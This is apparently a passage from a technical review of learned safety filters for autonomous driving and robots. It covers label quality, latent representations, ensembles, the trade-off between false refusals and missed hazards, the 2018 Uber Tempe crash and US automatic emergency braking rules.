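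Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, correct labels in simulated car racing. A state in a failed run isn't necessarily unsafe, because the car may have made its mistake later. They therefore remove such a state from the unsafe examples if it lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the nearby states from successful runs.

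If the neighbourhood is too small, few states have enough neighbours, and safe states keep their unsafe labels. If it is too large, the shape can stretch across a sharp corner of the safe region and remove states that really are unsafe. The method works best when states have few dimensions, as in this racing task, where they have six. In a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, almost no state lies between its neighbours, so the rule would correct few labels.

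Cao and colleagues used the corrected labels to train a driving policy rather than a filter. With camera images as input, the policy completed 50 laps in a row within about 80 rounds of training, while a policy trained only to imitate the expert never completed ten in a row. The policy trained with corrected labels averaged 5.67 seconds per lap, compared with the expert's 4.81. Cao and colleagues didn't train the same policy on uncorrected labels, so the comparison with the imitation-only policy shows the value of the whole safety term, not the label correction alone.

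### Learning labels from what experts avoid

Engineers can also infer unsafe states from safe driving alone. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) compares an expert with a reference controller that pursues the same goal but ignores safety. If the controller would drive through a region the expert goes around, the region is probably unsafe.

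The method starts with no constraint. It then alternates between simulating the reference controller under the current constraint and training a new constraint function to distinguish the simulated states from those the expert visited. Once the constraint function converges, the method uses it to label new simulated trajectories and trains a barrier on those labels.

The evaluation measures the effect of label quality unusually directly, because Yang and Sibai trained another barrier on trajectories from the same controller with the true labels:

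| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goals reached, learned labels | Goals reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can move in any direction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

On the drone, imperfect labels raised the collision rate more than tenfold. A slower version of the method, which retrains the barrier in every round, reduced the collision rate to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with true labels. So label quality alone can determine whether a learned barrier works, even with known dynamics and no camera images.

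The learned labels can also make a filter too cautious. In the first task, the expert drove mostly near the obstacle, and the constraint function marked distant open space as unsafe because the expert had rarely been there. Similarly, if the expert's states lie close together, iDBF's original method of generating unsafe examples from unlikely actions places those examples among the expert's states, so the same region is labeled both safe and unsafe.

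None of these methods would transfer easily to DeepAccident. Inverse constraint learning needs a simulator with known dynamics and a reference controller, and its performance depends strongly on the threshold that separates safe from unsafe labels. The method of Yu and colleagues also needs the vehicle's dynamics. A filter on camera latents has to use learned dynamics, which creates another problem.

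### Learned dynamics that ignore the action

When the action enters the dynamics linearly, the barrier inequality has one part that depends only on the state and another that contains the action:

[∇B(x)·f(x) + γ(B(x))] + ∇B(x)·g(x)u ≥ 0.

Yang and Sibai found that the part in brackets was much larger than the action term in their iDBF and SABLAS filters, so those filters hardly responded to the action.

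The braking example shows what follows. At 6 metres per second, with γ(B) = 2B and u as the braking force in metres per second squared, the inequality is

[2B − 6] + 1.2u ≥ 0.

Suppose the learned dynamics shrink the effect of the action to a twentieth of its true size, from 1.2u to 0.06u. Seven metres from the obstacle, B is 3.4 and the bracket is 0.8. Accelerating at 3 metres per second squared makes the true left-hand side −2.8, so a correct filter rejects it, but the faulty filter calculates 0.62 and accepts it. Five metres from the obstacle, B is 1.4 and the bracket is −3.2. Full braking would prevent the crash and makes the true left-hand side 2.8, but the faulty filter calculates −2.9 and rejects it.

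The published accuracies fit this finding. If the action hardly matters, a barrier filter should accept safe actions about as often as it recognises safe states. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point in nine of the ten combinations of barrier method and input. With iDBF and VC-1, for example, they are 92.4% and 91.7%. This match doesn't prove that the action hardly matters, because most safe actions happen in scenes where almost any action would be safe.

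It may also explain why the barrier filters miss so many unsafe actions. They are trained to classify the states just before a collision as safe, so a filter that takes only the state as input should accept the unsafe actions in those states.

Yang and Sibai suggest that the dynamics model is inaccurate because accidents are rare in the data. If so, class imbalance also does harm through the dynamics model, and weights in the barrier loss can't correct this because the dynamics model has its own loss.

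The lack of alternative actions in the recorded data may be an equally important cause. Suppose the recorded action is always the same function of the state, u = k(x). Then the model ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u predicts the data exactly as well as the model ẋ = f(x) + g(x)k(x), in which the action has no effect.

DeepAccident comes close to this case. The action is the car's velocity, and the state x already includes the velocity from a tenth of a second earlier. At 10 metres per second, even braking at 5 metres per second squared changes the velocity by only 5% in that time. The model can therefore predict most of what happens next without using the current action. If this is the main cause, adding more similar crashes would not help much. The data would need different actions in similar situations, such as the scripted mistakes in SAFER.

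### What the input leaves out

Even perfect labels can't help a filter whose input doesn't show what makes an action unsafe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two cases. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the system is violating a safety constraint now. For instance, a cooking robot with an ordinary colour camera can't see that a pan is too hot. In a prediction gap, the failure is visible once it happens but can't be reliably predicted. The robot can recognise a spill, but its observations may not show beforehand whether the bottle it is about to tip is full.

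A camera image may not show that the road is icy, and it can't show whether an oncoming driver is about to turn. If the image lacks this information, no encoder can recover it from the image.

An encoder can also discard something plainly visible. A world model's encoder learns to produce latents that are easy to predict, and encoding a small obstacle may contribute little to that goal. A different encoder could help in this case. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, describes a way to measure how much a latent leaves out.

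### Overlap and the minimum number of false refusals

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian group similar latents and similar actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains at least one unsafe example. Grouping is necessary because two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so counting identical latents with opposite labels would find almost none.

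For a filter that makes one decision per cell, the overlap is the lowest false refusal rate it can have on the data without missing an unsafe action. A filter with no misses must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe example. It therefore also refuses all the safe examples in those cells, and their share of all safe examples is the overlap. A filter that refuses only these cells has no misses and reaches this minimum.

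Consider 1,000 safe and 50 unsafe examples in four cells:

| Cell | Safe examples | Unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 |
| B | 250 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 15 |
| D | 50 | 30 |

Cells B, C and D contain 400 of the 1,000 safe examples, so the overlap is 40%. If the filter refuses all three cells, unsafe accuracy is 100% and safe accuracy is 60%. If it accepts cell B, unsafe accuracy falls to 90% and safe accuracy rises to 85%. If it also accepts cell C, unsafe accuracy falls to 60% and safe accuracy rises to 95%. Changing the class weights or the threshold can only move the filter from one such combination to another.

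A better latent can improve this trade-off. Suppose it splits cell B into one cell with 240 safe examples and another with 10 safe and 5 unsafe ones. The overlap drops to 16%, so a filter that rejects every unsafe action now accepts 84% of safe ones.

The overlap depends on the cell size. With very small cells, every example has its own cell and the overlap is zero, even if the latent is useless. The measure is therefore suited to comparing latents at the same cell size, not to judging one latent alone.

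### Three latents compared

The experiment uses a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block placed at random in each episode. The filter receives the ball's position and velocity and two small camera images, and only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes, and the ball brakes if the filter refuses the action. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The simulator checks this directly, so the labels have none of the faults of the five-frame rule.

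Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compare three latents:

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model, with the prediction of safety labels added to its training.
- The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller encoder trained only on safety labels. The planner continues to use the original world model.

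They divide each latent into 100 groups and the actions into nine, which gives 900 cells. They also train the same small classifier on each latent and use conformal calibration to limit its miss rate to 2%.

To test whether a latent registers the block, they build 600 pairs of scenes. The ball and the action are the same in both scenes, and only the block's position differs, so the action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it judges both scenes correctly.

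| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Misses among actions unsafe only because of the block | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 10% |
| Safety | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 86% |

All three filters miss about 2% of unsafe actions overall, so the differences in refusals come from the latents and the classifiers trained on them. The filter that uses the safety latent falsely refuses safe actions roughly half as often as either of the others.

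The scene pairs are the clearest evidence that a threshold can't restore missing information. With the planner latent, the filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The two latents in a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as the latents of unsafe scenes from different pairs. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had removed almost all information about it. A different threshold would only change how many pairs have both scenes refused and how many have both accepted.

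Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian trained this version only once, with a weight of one on the safety loss, and a higher weight might work better.

The advantage of the safety latent grows as the limit on misses becomes stricter. At a 20% limit, all three filters refuse about 4% of safe actions. At a 0.2% limit, the filter on the safety latent refuses 28%, and the other two refuse 64% and 67%.

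A trained classifier can do better than the best filter that makes one decision per cell, because it uses the latent itself and can distinguish examples within a cell. On the safety latent, the per-cell filter described earlier refuses 42 to 44% of safe actions and misses just over 1% of unsafe ones. A classifier trained on the same latent refuses only 20.5% of safe actions when limited to missing 1% of unsafe ones. The overlap therefore measures how mixed the classes are, but does not set a minimum error for every filter.

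The form of the input matters as well as the information in it. Given exact positions, the same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions at the 2% limit, compared with 16.1% when given the safety latent. The exact positions include all the information in the safety latent, so the separate encoder must have put that information into a form that was easier to learn from.

### Effects on the planner

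Mootz, Amani and Akhavian then let the planner steer the ball with each filter in place. They ran 150 episodes, and the goal was reachable in 109 of them. The table gives stopped episodes and goals reached as shares of those 109 episodes and contacts as shares of all 150. An episode counts as stopped if the ball neither reaches the goal nor touches anything within 60 actions.

| Filter | Stopped | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
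|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact positions | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. It touched walls somewhat more often than with the other filters, perhaps partly because the filters on the planner latent and the jointly trained latent stopped the ball in most episodes, which left fewer chances for a collision. The filter on the safety latent also used a slightly different classifier here, trained together with its encoder. On recorded data, that classifier refused 19.4% of safe actions instead of 16.1%.

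The result comes from one simulated maze and one world model. A ball that can always brake to a stop is also much simpler than a car in traffic, where stopping can cause a crash.

### Whether the driving filters have the same fault

Yang and Sibai's results with exact positions suggest that information lost by the frozen backbones isn't the main problem. Like the planner latent, the backbones were trained without safety labels from the task, so they could have discarded details that matter for collisions. But if this were the main problem, iDBF should have ranked actions better when given the exact position and velocity of every road user. Its AUC was 0.77 with these inputs, lower than the 0.83 with VC-1.

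This evidence has limits. Yang and Sibai suggest that images show useful details that exact positions lack, such as the poses of other road users. The maze experiment shows that exact positions can be harder to learn from than a good latent. Neither input shows what another driver is about to do, so filters using either one may have the same difficulty predicting it.

Measuring the overlap of the four backbones on DeepAccident would help only with better labels. If an unsafe action that happened not to lead to a crash is labeled safe and falls in the same cell as a similar action that did, it raises the overlap, even though the two actions belong together in the latent space. A high overlap on the present labels could therefore come from either the backbone or the five-frame rule.

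## Whether a remedy improves the filter or only shifts its errors

Unsafe accuracy can rise because a filter has become better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, or only because it now refuses more of both. Changing a fixed threshold can't raise both accuracies at once, so a remedy has improved the filter if both rise, or if one rises while the other stays the same. If one rises and the other falls, the new filter must be compared with the old filter's trade-off curve, which gives the unsafe accuracy the old filter would reach at the new filter's safe accuracy. The remedy has improved the filter if the new unsafe accuracy is higher than that.

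A higher balanced accuracy cannot replace this comparison, because changing the threshold alone can raise it. In the earlier two-curve example, lowering the threshold from 3.30 to 1 raises balanced accuracy from 55% to 84% without changing how the filter ranks actions.

*WAtcher* (2026), on robot manipulation, compares two monitors but doesn't establish which is better at telling hazards from safe recordings. GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose model, detected 43 of 57 hazards, while Safe-Guard, a specially trained monitor, detected 36. But GPT-6-Astra also flagged 27% of the safe recordings, compared with 9% for Safe-Guard. If Safe-Guard's scores follow two normal curves, lowering its threshold until it also flagged 27% of safe recordings would let it detect about 49 hazards. Confirming this would require Safe-Guard's measured detection and false-alarm rates at different thresholds.

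A remedy can pass the test without retraining the network. Huriot and colleagues' method, which adjusts the threshold at every step, passed it because a trade-off curve covers only filters that apply the same threshold to every action.

### A smaller gap on much the same curve

In December 2024, two months after Yang and Sibai reported the gap, Tabbara and Sibai retrained all three methods on DeepAccident with the CLIP and VC-1 backbones as part of an early attempt to make these filters more reliable. The gap was smaller even before they combined any filters. Their iDBF filters with VC-1 averaged 75.72% accuracy on safe actions and 71.14% on unsafe ones, compared with 92.36% and 44.51% in the first study.

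Balanced accuracy rose from 68.4% to 73.4%, but the trade-off between accepting safe actions and refusing unsafe ones may hardly have changed. If the filter's scores for safe and unsafe actions follow normal curves that match the new pair of accuracies, a threshold that accepts 92.36% of safe actions would refuse about 43% of unsafe ones, nearly the same as in the first study. Tabbara and Sibai varied the training settings as well as the random starting weights, which may have moved the operating point.

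### Four ways to combine filters

Tabbara and Sibai trained five filters for each pair of method and backbone, 30 in all, and combined them in four ways:

- Plain averaging takes the mean of the members' scores, such as the left-hand sides of their barrier inequalities, and accepts the action if the mean is zero or more.
- Weighted averaging learns how much each member should count. Its loss gives errors on unsafe actions more weight than errors on safe ones. The weight is 18 where the same loss measures how much an ensemble improves on its members.
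- Majority voting accepts an action only if more than half of the members accept it, so a tie means refusal.
- Consensus asks two members first and calls a larger ensemble only if they disagree.

Averaging and voting can give different results because the scores of the ensemble's filters have no common scale. If three filters score an action at 6, −1 and −1, averaging accepts the action because the mean is positive, but voting rejects it by two to one.

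The published results suggest that a few filters with large scores dominated the plain average. Averaging five iDBF filters with CLIP gives safe and unsafe accuracies of (92.47, 48.10), while averaging five with VC-1 gives (77.32, 69.84). Averaging all ten gives (90.68, 53.2), much closer to the CLIP result. Adding the other 20 filters barely changes this, to (90.47, 53.53), even though ten of them are DH filters that refuse most safe actions.

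Each DH filter has one vote, like every other filter. An action needs 16 of 30 votes to pass, so if all ten DH filters refuse it, at least 16 of the 20 barrier filters must accept it for it to pass.

### Which ensembles pass the test

The table compares the ensembles and larger networks with a single iDBF filter that uses VC-1, the kind with the highest balanced accuracy. All figures are percentages. The last column estimates this filter's unsafe accuracy if only its threshold changed, assuming normal score curves.

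| Filter | Safe accuracy | Unsafe accuracy | Single filter at the same safe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single iDBF filter, VC-1 | 75.72 | 71.14 | 71 |
| Vote of five iDBF filters, VC-1 | 77.06 | 73.10 | 70 |
| Vote of ten iDBF filters, both backbones | 84.15 | 69.29 | 60 |
| Vote of all 30 filters | 76.99 | 80.98 | 70 |
| Plain average of all 30 filters | 90.47 | 53.53 | 48 |
| Deeper iDBF network, VC-1 | 88.81 | 50.54 | 52 |
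| Wider iDBF network, VC-1 | 94.89 | 38.77 | 35 |

The vote of all 30 filters passes because it gains about ten points of unsafe accuracy and one point of safe accuracy over the average single filter, and a threshold shift can't raise both. Combining the backbones seems to matter more than combining the methods. A vote of the 15 VC-1 filters has 70.19% safe accuracy and 81.25% unsafe accuracy, and adding the 15 CLIP filters raises safe accuracy by nearly seven points while lowering unsafe accuracy by only 0.27. By the normal-curve estimate, combining methods adds only three points of unsafe accuracy, since the vote of ten iDBF filters would reach 78% if its threshold were lowered to match the full vote's safe accuracy.

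Voting among filters of the same kind gives little evidence of a better filter. With VC-1, voting raises the two accuracies by 1.3 and 2.0 points for five iDBF filters and by 0.9 and 1.7 points for five SABLAS filters, but the individual filters vary by six or seven points. These gains are measured against the average member, which slightly favours the ensemble. If five filters have the same curve but different thresholds, the average of their operating points lies below the curve, because the curve bulges outward. For iDBF, this effect alone is about one point.

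When the filters in an ensemble share a bias, voting can strengthen it. The ten DH filters average about 32% accuracy on safe actions, but a vote among them is 19.02% accurate on safe actions and 99.46% accurate on unsafe ones.

Learning the weights slightly improved both accuracies in one comparison, the ten SABLAS and iDBF filters with VC-1, where the pair rose from (78.53, 67.93) to (79.08, 72.01). For iDBF alone, it raised unsafe accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered safe accuracy by 2.1, so the test doesn't show whether those filters improved or only shifted their errors.

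Tabbara and Sibai designed one version of consensus to exploit the gap between safe and unsafe accuracy. It pairs a SABLAS filter that accepts most safe actions with a DH filter that refuses most unsafe ones, and settles their disagreements by a vote of all 30 filters. They reason that when the SABLAS filter accepts an action and the DH filter refuses it, each is judging the kind of action it classifies best. But these decisions are weaker evidence than a refusal by the SABLAS filter or an acceptance by the DH filter, because the SABLAS filter also accepts many unsafe actions and the DH filter also refuses most safe ones. The pair disagreed on 58.92% of actions and reached (76.37, 76.88) on average. A more balanced pair disagreed on only 21.67% and reached (77.59, 75.75). Consensus saves computation, but both versions lose at least four points of unsafe accuracy compared with the full vote.

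### What the missing threshold sweep leaves open

Tabbara and Sibai rank voting above plain averaging, but they give only one operating point for each ensemble. The full vote is 27 points more accurate on unsafe actions than the average of the same filters, and 13 points less accurate on safe ones. Under normal curves fitted to the vote's results, raising the threshold until safe accuracy matched the average's 90.47% would leave unsafe accuracy at about 62%. A threshold difference could therefore explain about 19 of the 27 points. They could measure the rest by varying the number of votes an action needs from 1 to 30 and varying the threshold on the average score.

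The test set is also small. The published percentages are consistent with 368 unsafe actions, so the vote's ten-point gain amounts to about 36 actions. The 368 actions probably come from about 46 crashes, and filters tend to make the same error on neighbouring frames. If each crash counts as one observation, an accuracy of 81% has a standard error of almost six points. The difference between the two filters is somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because both were tested on the same crashes.

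Tabbara and Sibai also report that the full vote's error rate is 36.8% lower than its average member's. That average is easy to beat because it includes the ten DH filters, which wrongly refuse about two thirds of safe actions. They also trained filters on four of the simulated towns and tested them on the other three. In the new towns, voting reduced the error rate on actions by 9.4% for SABLAS and 0.9% for iDBF, compared with 10.7% and 2.4% in the familiar towns. They don't give separate accuracies for safe and unsafe actions in this test, so it is unclear which kind of error fell.

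An ensemble that beats its average member may still be worse than its best one. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, five filters each controlled a simulated car that had to overtake on a highway. Without a filter, 46% of runs ended in a collision or off the road. The five filters averaged 8%, the best had 2%, and the ensemble had 4%. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the ensemble and its best member differ by one failed run.

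### Larger networks

Tabbara and Sibai also trained larger single networks to check whether ensembles do better only because they have more parameters. The ordinary filters have two hidden layers of 64 units. Some of the larger networks are deeper, with five hidden layers of 95 units and about eight times as many parameters as the ordinary filters. Others are wider, with two hidden layers of 220 units and about ten times as many parameters.

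Both larger iDBF networks have higher safe accuracy and much lower unsafe accuracy than the ordinary filter. In the table above, the deeper network is within about one point of the ordinary filter's estimated curve, and the wider one is slightly above it. These results don't support Tabbara and Sibai's conclusion that the smaller networks perform better, which they suggest is because the larger ones overfit the limited data.

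They also rate the wider networks below the deeper ones, but the threshold could explain this too. The wider SABLAS network accepts 91.95% of safe actions and refuses 46.55% of unsafe ones. An ordinary SABLAS filter with its threshold raised to reach the same safe accuracy would refuse only about 38% of unsafe actions. The wider network may therefore be the better filter, with a poorly chosen threshold.

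### Fine-tuning the backbone

The same laboratory's 2025 study of latent filters tested another remedy, fine-tuning the backbone along with the filter instead of keeping the backbone frozen. In the study's simplest driving task, a car moving at constant speed had to reach a goal without hitting two obstacles. With each of six backbones, the car reached the goal in 98% of episodes both before and after fine-tuning, while safety violations fell. With DINO-CLS, the summary vector of a general-purpose vision network called DINO, violations fell from 4.96 to 0.60 per episode. If task success is used in place of safe accuracy, fine-tuning improved the filter rather than only shifting its errors.

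The harder task was the arena with hazards, where the car without a filter averaged 61 violations per episode and always reached the goal.

| Backbone | Violations, frozen | Violations, fine-tuned | Goals reached, frozen | Goals reached, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-CLS | 48.62 | 30.68 | 44% | 26% |
| DINO, all image patches | 57.70 | 35.78 | 20% | 26% |
| VC-1 | 53.48 | 19.40 | 38% | 24% |
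| R3M | 73.42 | 48.52 | 86% | 32% |
| ResNet | 54.82 | 19.74 | 42% | 20% |
| World model's own encoder | 48.26 | 35.70 | 32% | 6% |

Fine-tuning both reduces violations and raises the share of goals reached only for DINO with all image patches. With the other five backbones, it reduces violations but also the share of goals reached, so it may only have made the filter more cautious. The frozen filter with R3M, a backbone pre-trained for robot manipulation, is worse on both measures than no filter. Sweeping the threshold at which each filter hands over to its backup policy would show which of the other changes are real improvements.

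The study also trained classifiers to recognise failure states, such as collisions, and plotted their accuracy on failures against their accuracy on other states. Classifiers with frozen backbones did about as well as those that used the world model's own encoder, while those with a vision network trained from scratch did noticeably worse. In the car-following task in CARLA, fine-tuning raised the study's correlation score from 0.238 to 0.600 with DINO-CLS but lowered it from 0.556 to 0.428 with VC-1. A better failure classifier didn't guarantee a better filter. DINO with all image patches gave some of the best classifiers, but its filters never had the fewest violations.

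### An experiment to separate the three explanations

None of these studies changes one possible cause of the gap at a time and measures the whole trade-off curve. An experiment on one dataset could do so by varying four things separately:

| What changes | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Number of distinct crashes in training | The AUC rises as crashes are added |
| Weight on unsafe errors in the loss | The operating point moves, but the curve stays the same |
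| Training labels | Corrected labels raise the AUC |
| Latent | A different latent raises the AUC with the same crashes and labels |

The experiment would have to include both iDBF and DH, because their gaps in accuracy between safe and unsafe actions run in opposite directions on the same data. It should also test some combinations of remedies, since training on more crashes might help only when the labels are correct. Every filter must be tested on the same crashes with the same corrected labels.

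DeepAccident can't supply those labels, because it records only one action per scene. Researchers would need a new set of CARLA scenes that they could restart from the same moment with different actions, including full braking. An action would count as unsafe if no later driving could prevent a crash.

A useful first step is to measure how much safety information each latent contains. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* does this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the latent reduces uncertainty about safety. If a latent contains the information but the filter still ranks actions poorly, the problem is in the training data or method.

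The moving-ball study, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, already carries out the latent part on a small scale and repeats the calibration 200 times. At the 2% limit, false refusal rates in the middle 80% of repetitions range from 26 to 34% with the planner latent and from 14 to 18% with the safety latent. These ranges don't overlap, so the choice of calibration examples can't explain the difference.

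A driving version would need far more crashes than DeepAccident's test data provide. With about 400 independent test crashes, the standard error on an unsafe accuracy of 81% would fall to two percentage points. Simulation makes that many crashes feasible. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) deliberately generated 5,000 robot-arm trajectories, 88.6% of which contain at least one safety violation. The trade-off curve doesn't depend on the base rate, so such a high share of crashes in the test set would not distort it.

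## What each error costs on the road

The best point on a trade-off curve depends on how many false refusals are as bad as one miss, and people disagree about that number. Some think a filter should refuse whenever it is unclear whether an action is safe, because a miss can kill someone, while a false refusal causes a slight delay and some discomfort. Others think frequent false refusals are also dangerous, because a driver behind can run into a car that brakes for no reason, and people who stop trusting a filter weaken it or switch it off.

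Both sides can accept that allowing one unsafe action is far worse than refusing one safe action. Their disagreement matters because a filter can refuse thousands of safe actions for every unsafe one it stops.

### False refusals in an hour of driving

At ten decisions a second, a filter checks 36,000 actions an hour, almost all of them safe. Tabbara and Sibai's vote of 30 filters has 76.99% safe accuracy, so it would wrongly refuse about 8,300 actions an hour. A filter with 99.9% safe accuracy would still wrongly refuse about 36. To wrongly refuse only one an hour, a filter would need a safe accuracy of about 99.997%.

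Suppose that one action in 100,000 is unsafe, or about one every 2.8 hours. With the vote's unsafe accuracy of 81%, the filter stops 0.29 unsafe actions an hour. The table keeps that figure fixed and varies the safe accuracy:

| Safe accuracy | False refusals per hour | Share of refusals that are correct | False refusals per unsafe action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.99% | 8,284 | 0.0035% | 28,400 |
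| 99.9% | 36 | 0.8% | 123 |
| 99.997% | 1 | 23% | 3.4 |

The last column also gives each filter's break-even point. The filter in the first row is better than no filter only if one miss is worse than 28,400 false refusals.

Raising the vote's threshold would not produce the figures in the lower rows. If its scores for safe and unsafe actions each follow a normal curve, a threshold that accepts 99.9% of safe actions would refuse only 7% of unsafe ones, and one that accepts 99.997% would refuse less than 1%. Keeping 81% unsafe accuracy with one false refusal an hour would require an AUC of about 0.9997, compared with about 0.87 for the vote.

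There would be fewer interruptions than the hourly count of errors suggests, because a filter that wrongly refuses one action will often refuse the next. The 8,300 refusals could be 830 interruptions of one second each or 83 of ten seconds. Either way, the filter would interfere with safe driving for nearly 14 minutes of every hour. The accuracy on safe actions was measured with simulated cars on crossing paths at intersections, and the filter might make fewer errors on a quiet road.

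Many corrections are also small. If the nearest acceptable action is slightly gentler acceleration, a passenger may not notice the change. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of their effects unless we also know how hard the car brakes and for how long.

### When needless braking causes a crash

Suppose that a filter brakes at a metres per second squared for T seconds, and that the driver behind does the same τ seconds later. The gap between the cars then shrinks by

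a × T × τ.

If the filter brakes needlessly at 5 metres per second squared and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a single wrong decision lasting a tenth of a second shortens the gap between the cars by 0.75 metres. Three seconds of needless braking shortens it by 22.5 metres. At 20 metres per second, a driver following one second behind has a gap of only 20 metres, so the cars collide. Interruptions are therefore rarer but more dangerous when wrong decisions cluster, although on an empty road even a long interruption causes no collision from behind.

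The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. These collisions suggest that needless braking can lead to rear-end crashes, but the list doesn't show how many of the test vehicles had braked needlessly.

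False refusals can also cause harm indirectly, by leading people to turn a system off. Lane-keeping assistance, an example from Oh and colleagues, reduces lane departures but can make a car bounce between the lane markings, and some drivers lose confidence and disable it.

A filter with higher unsafe accuracy can still stop fewer unsafe actions if enough drivers switch it off. Under the same normal curves, raising the vote's threshold would lower its unsafe accuracy from 81% to 60% and its false refusal rate from 23% to about 9%. If everyone kept this more permissive filter on but more than 26% of drivers switched off the stricter original, the permissive filter would stop more unsafe actions overall.

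### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's driving system was controlling the vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, with one operator on board to take over in an emergency.

Uber had programmed the system to delay braking in an emergency, which it defined as a situation where preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During this delay, which Uber called action suppression, the system held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

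If the hazard remained after that second, the system braked up to its limits only when that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The recorded data show how this worked in the crash:

| Time before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
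| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 45 to 44 mph | Changed her classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Predicted that she would be in the car's path, and began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Gave up control when the operator turned the wheel |

The delay accounts for only part of the lost time. Each time the system changed her classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. More than four seconds passed between the first detection and the emergency.

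Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision either. By the time the system recognised the emergency, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Based on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, constant braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 17 mph, but braking that built up only at the permitted rate would have left it at 30 to 35 mph.

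The car's original emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it was off. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 of them, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

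The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the system to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

A one-second delay, which requires ten refusals in a row, would remove brief false alarms. If the vote's errors were independent from one decision to the next, the delay would reduce false alarms to about one every 67 hours but confirm only 12% of real hazards within the first second, during which a car at 43 mph travels 19 metres. Real errors cluster, so the delay would remove fewer false alarms than calculated here.

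Each side of the disagreement can use this crash as evidence. A miss killed someone, and engineers had weakened the emergency response because they were concerned about false alarms.

### Braking rules that test for both errors

Automatic emergency braking applies a similar check to human drivers, braking the car if the driver doesn't react to an imminent collision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has decided to require it on all new light vehicles. Its rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), sets out separate test procedures for braking behind other vehicles, braking for pedestrians and false activation. A system that brakes at everything therefore can't meet the standard.

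Manufacturers do not yet have to comply with the rule. In November 2024 NHTSA made minor corrections and rejected the other changes petitioners had requested. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, April 2026) reported that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether and when the rule would apply.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking, so it is still collecting evidence on the consequences of the second kind of error.

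Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that the delay "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The dispute is about how well automatic braking systems must perform, since most new cars already have one. Twenty manufacturers have now fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit the technology to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

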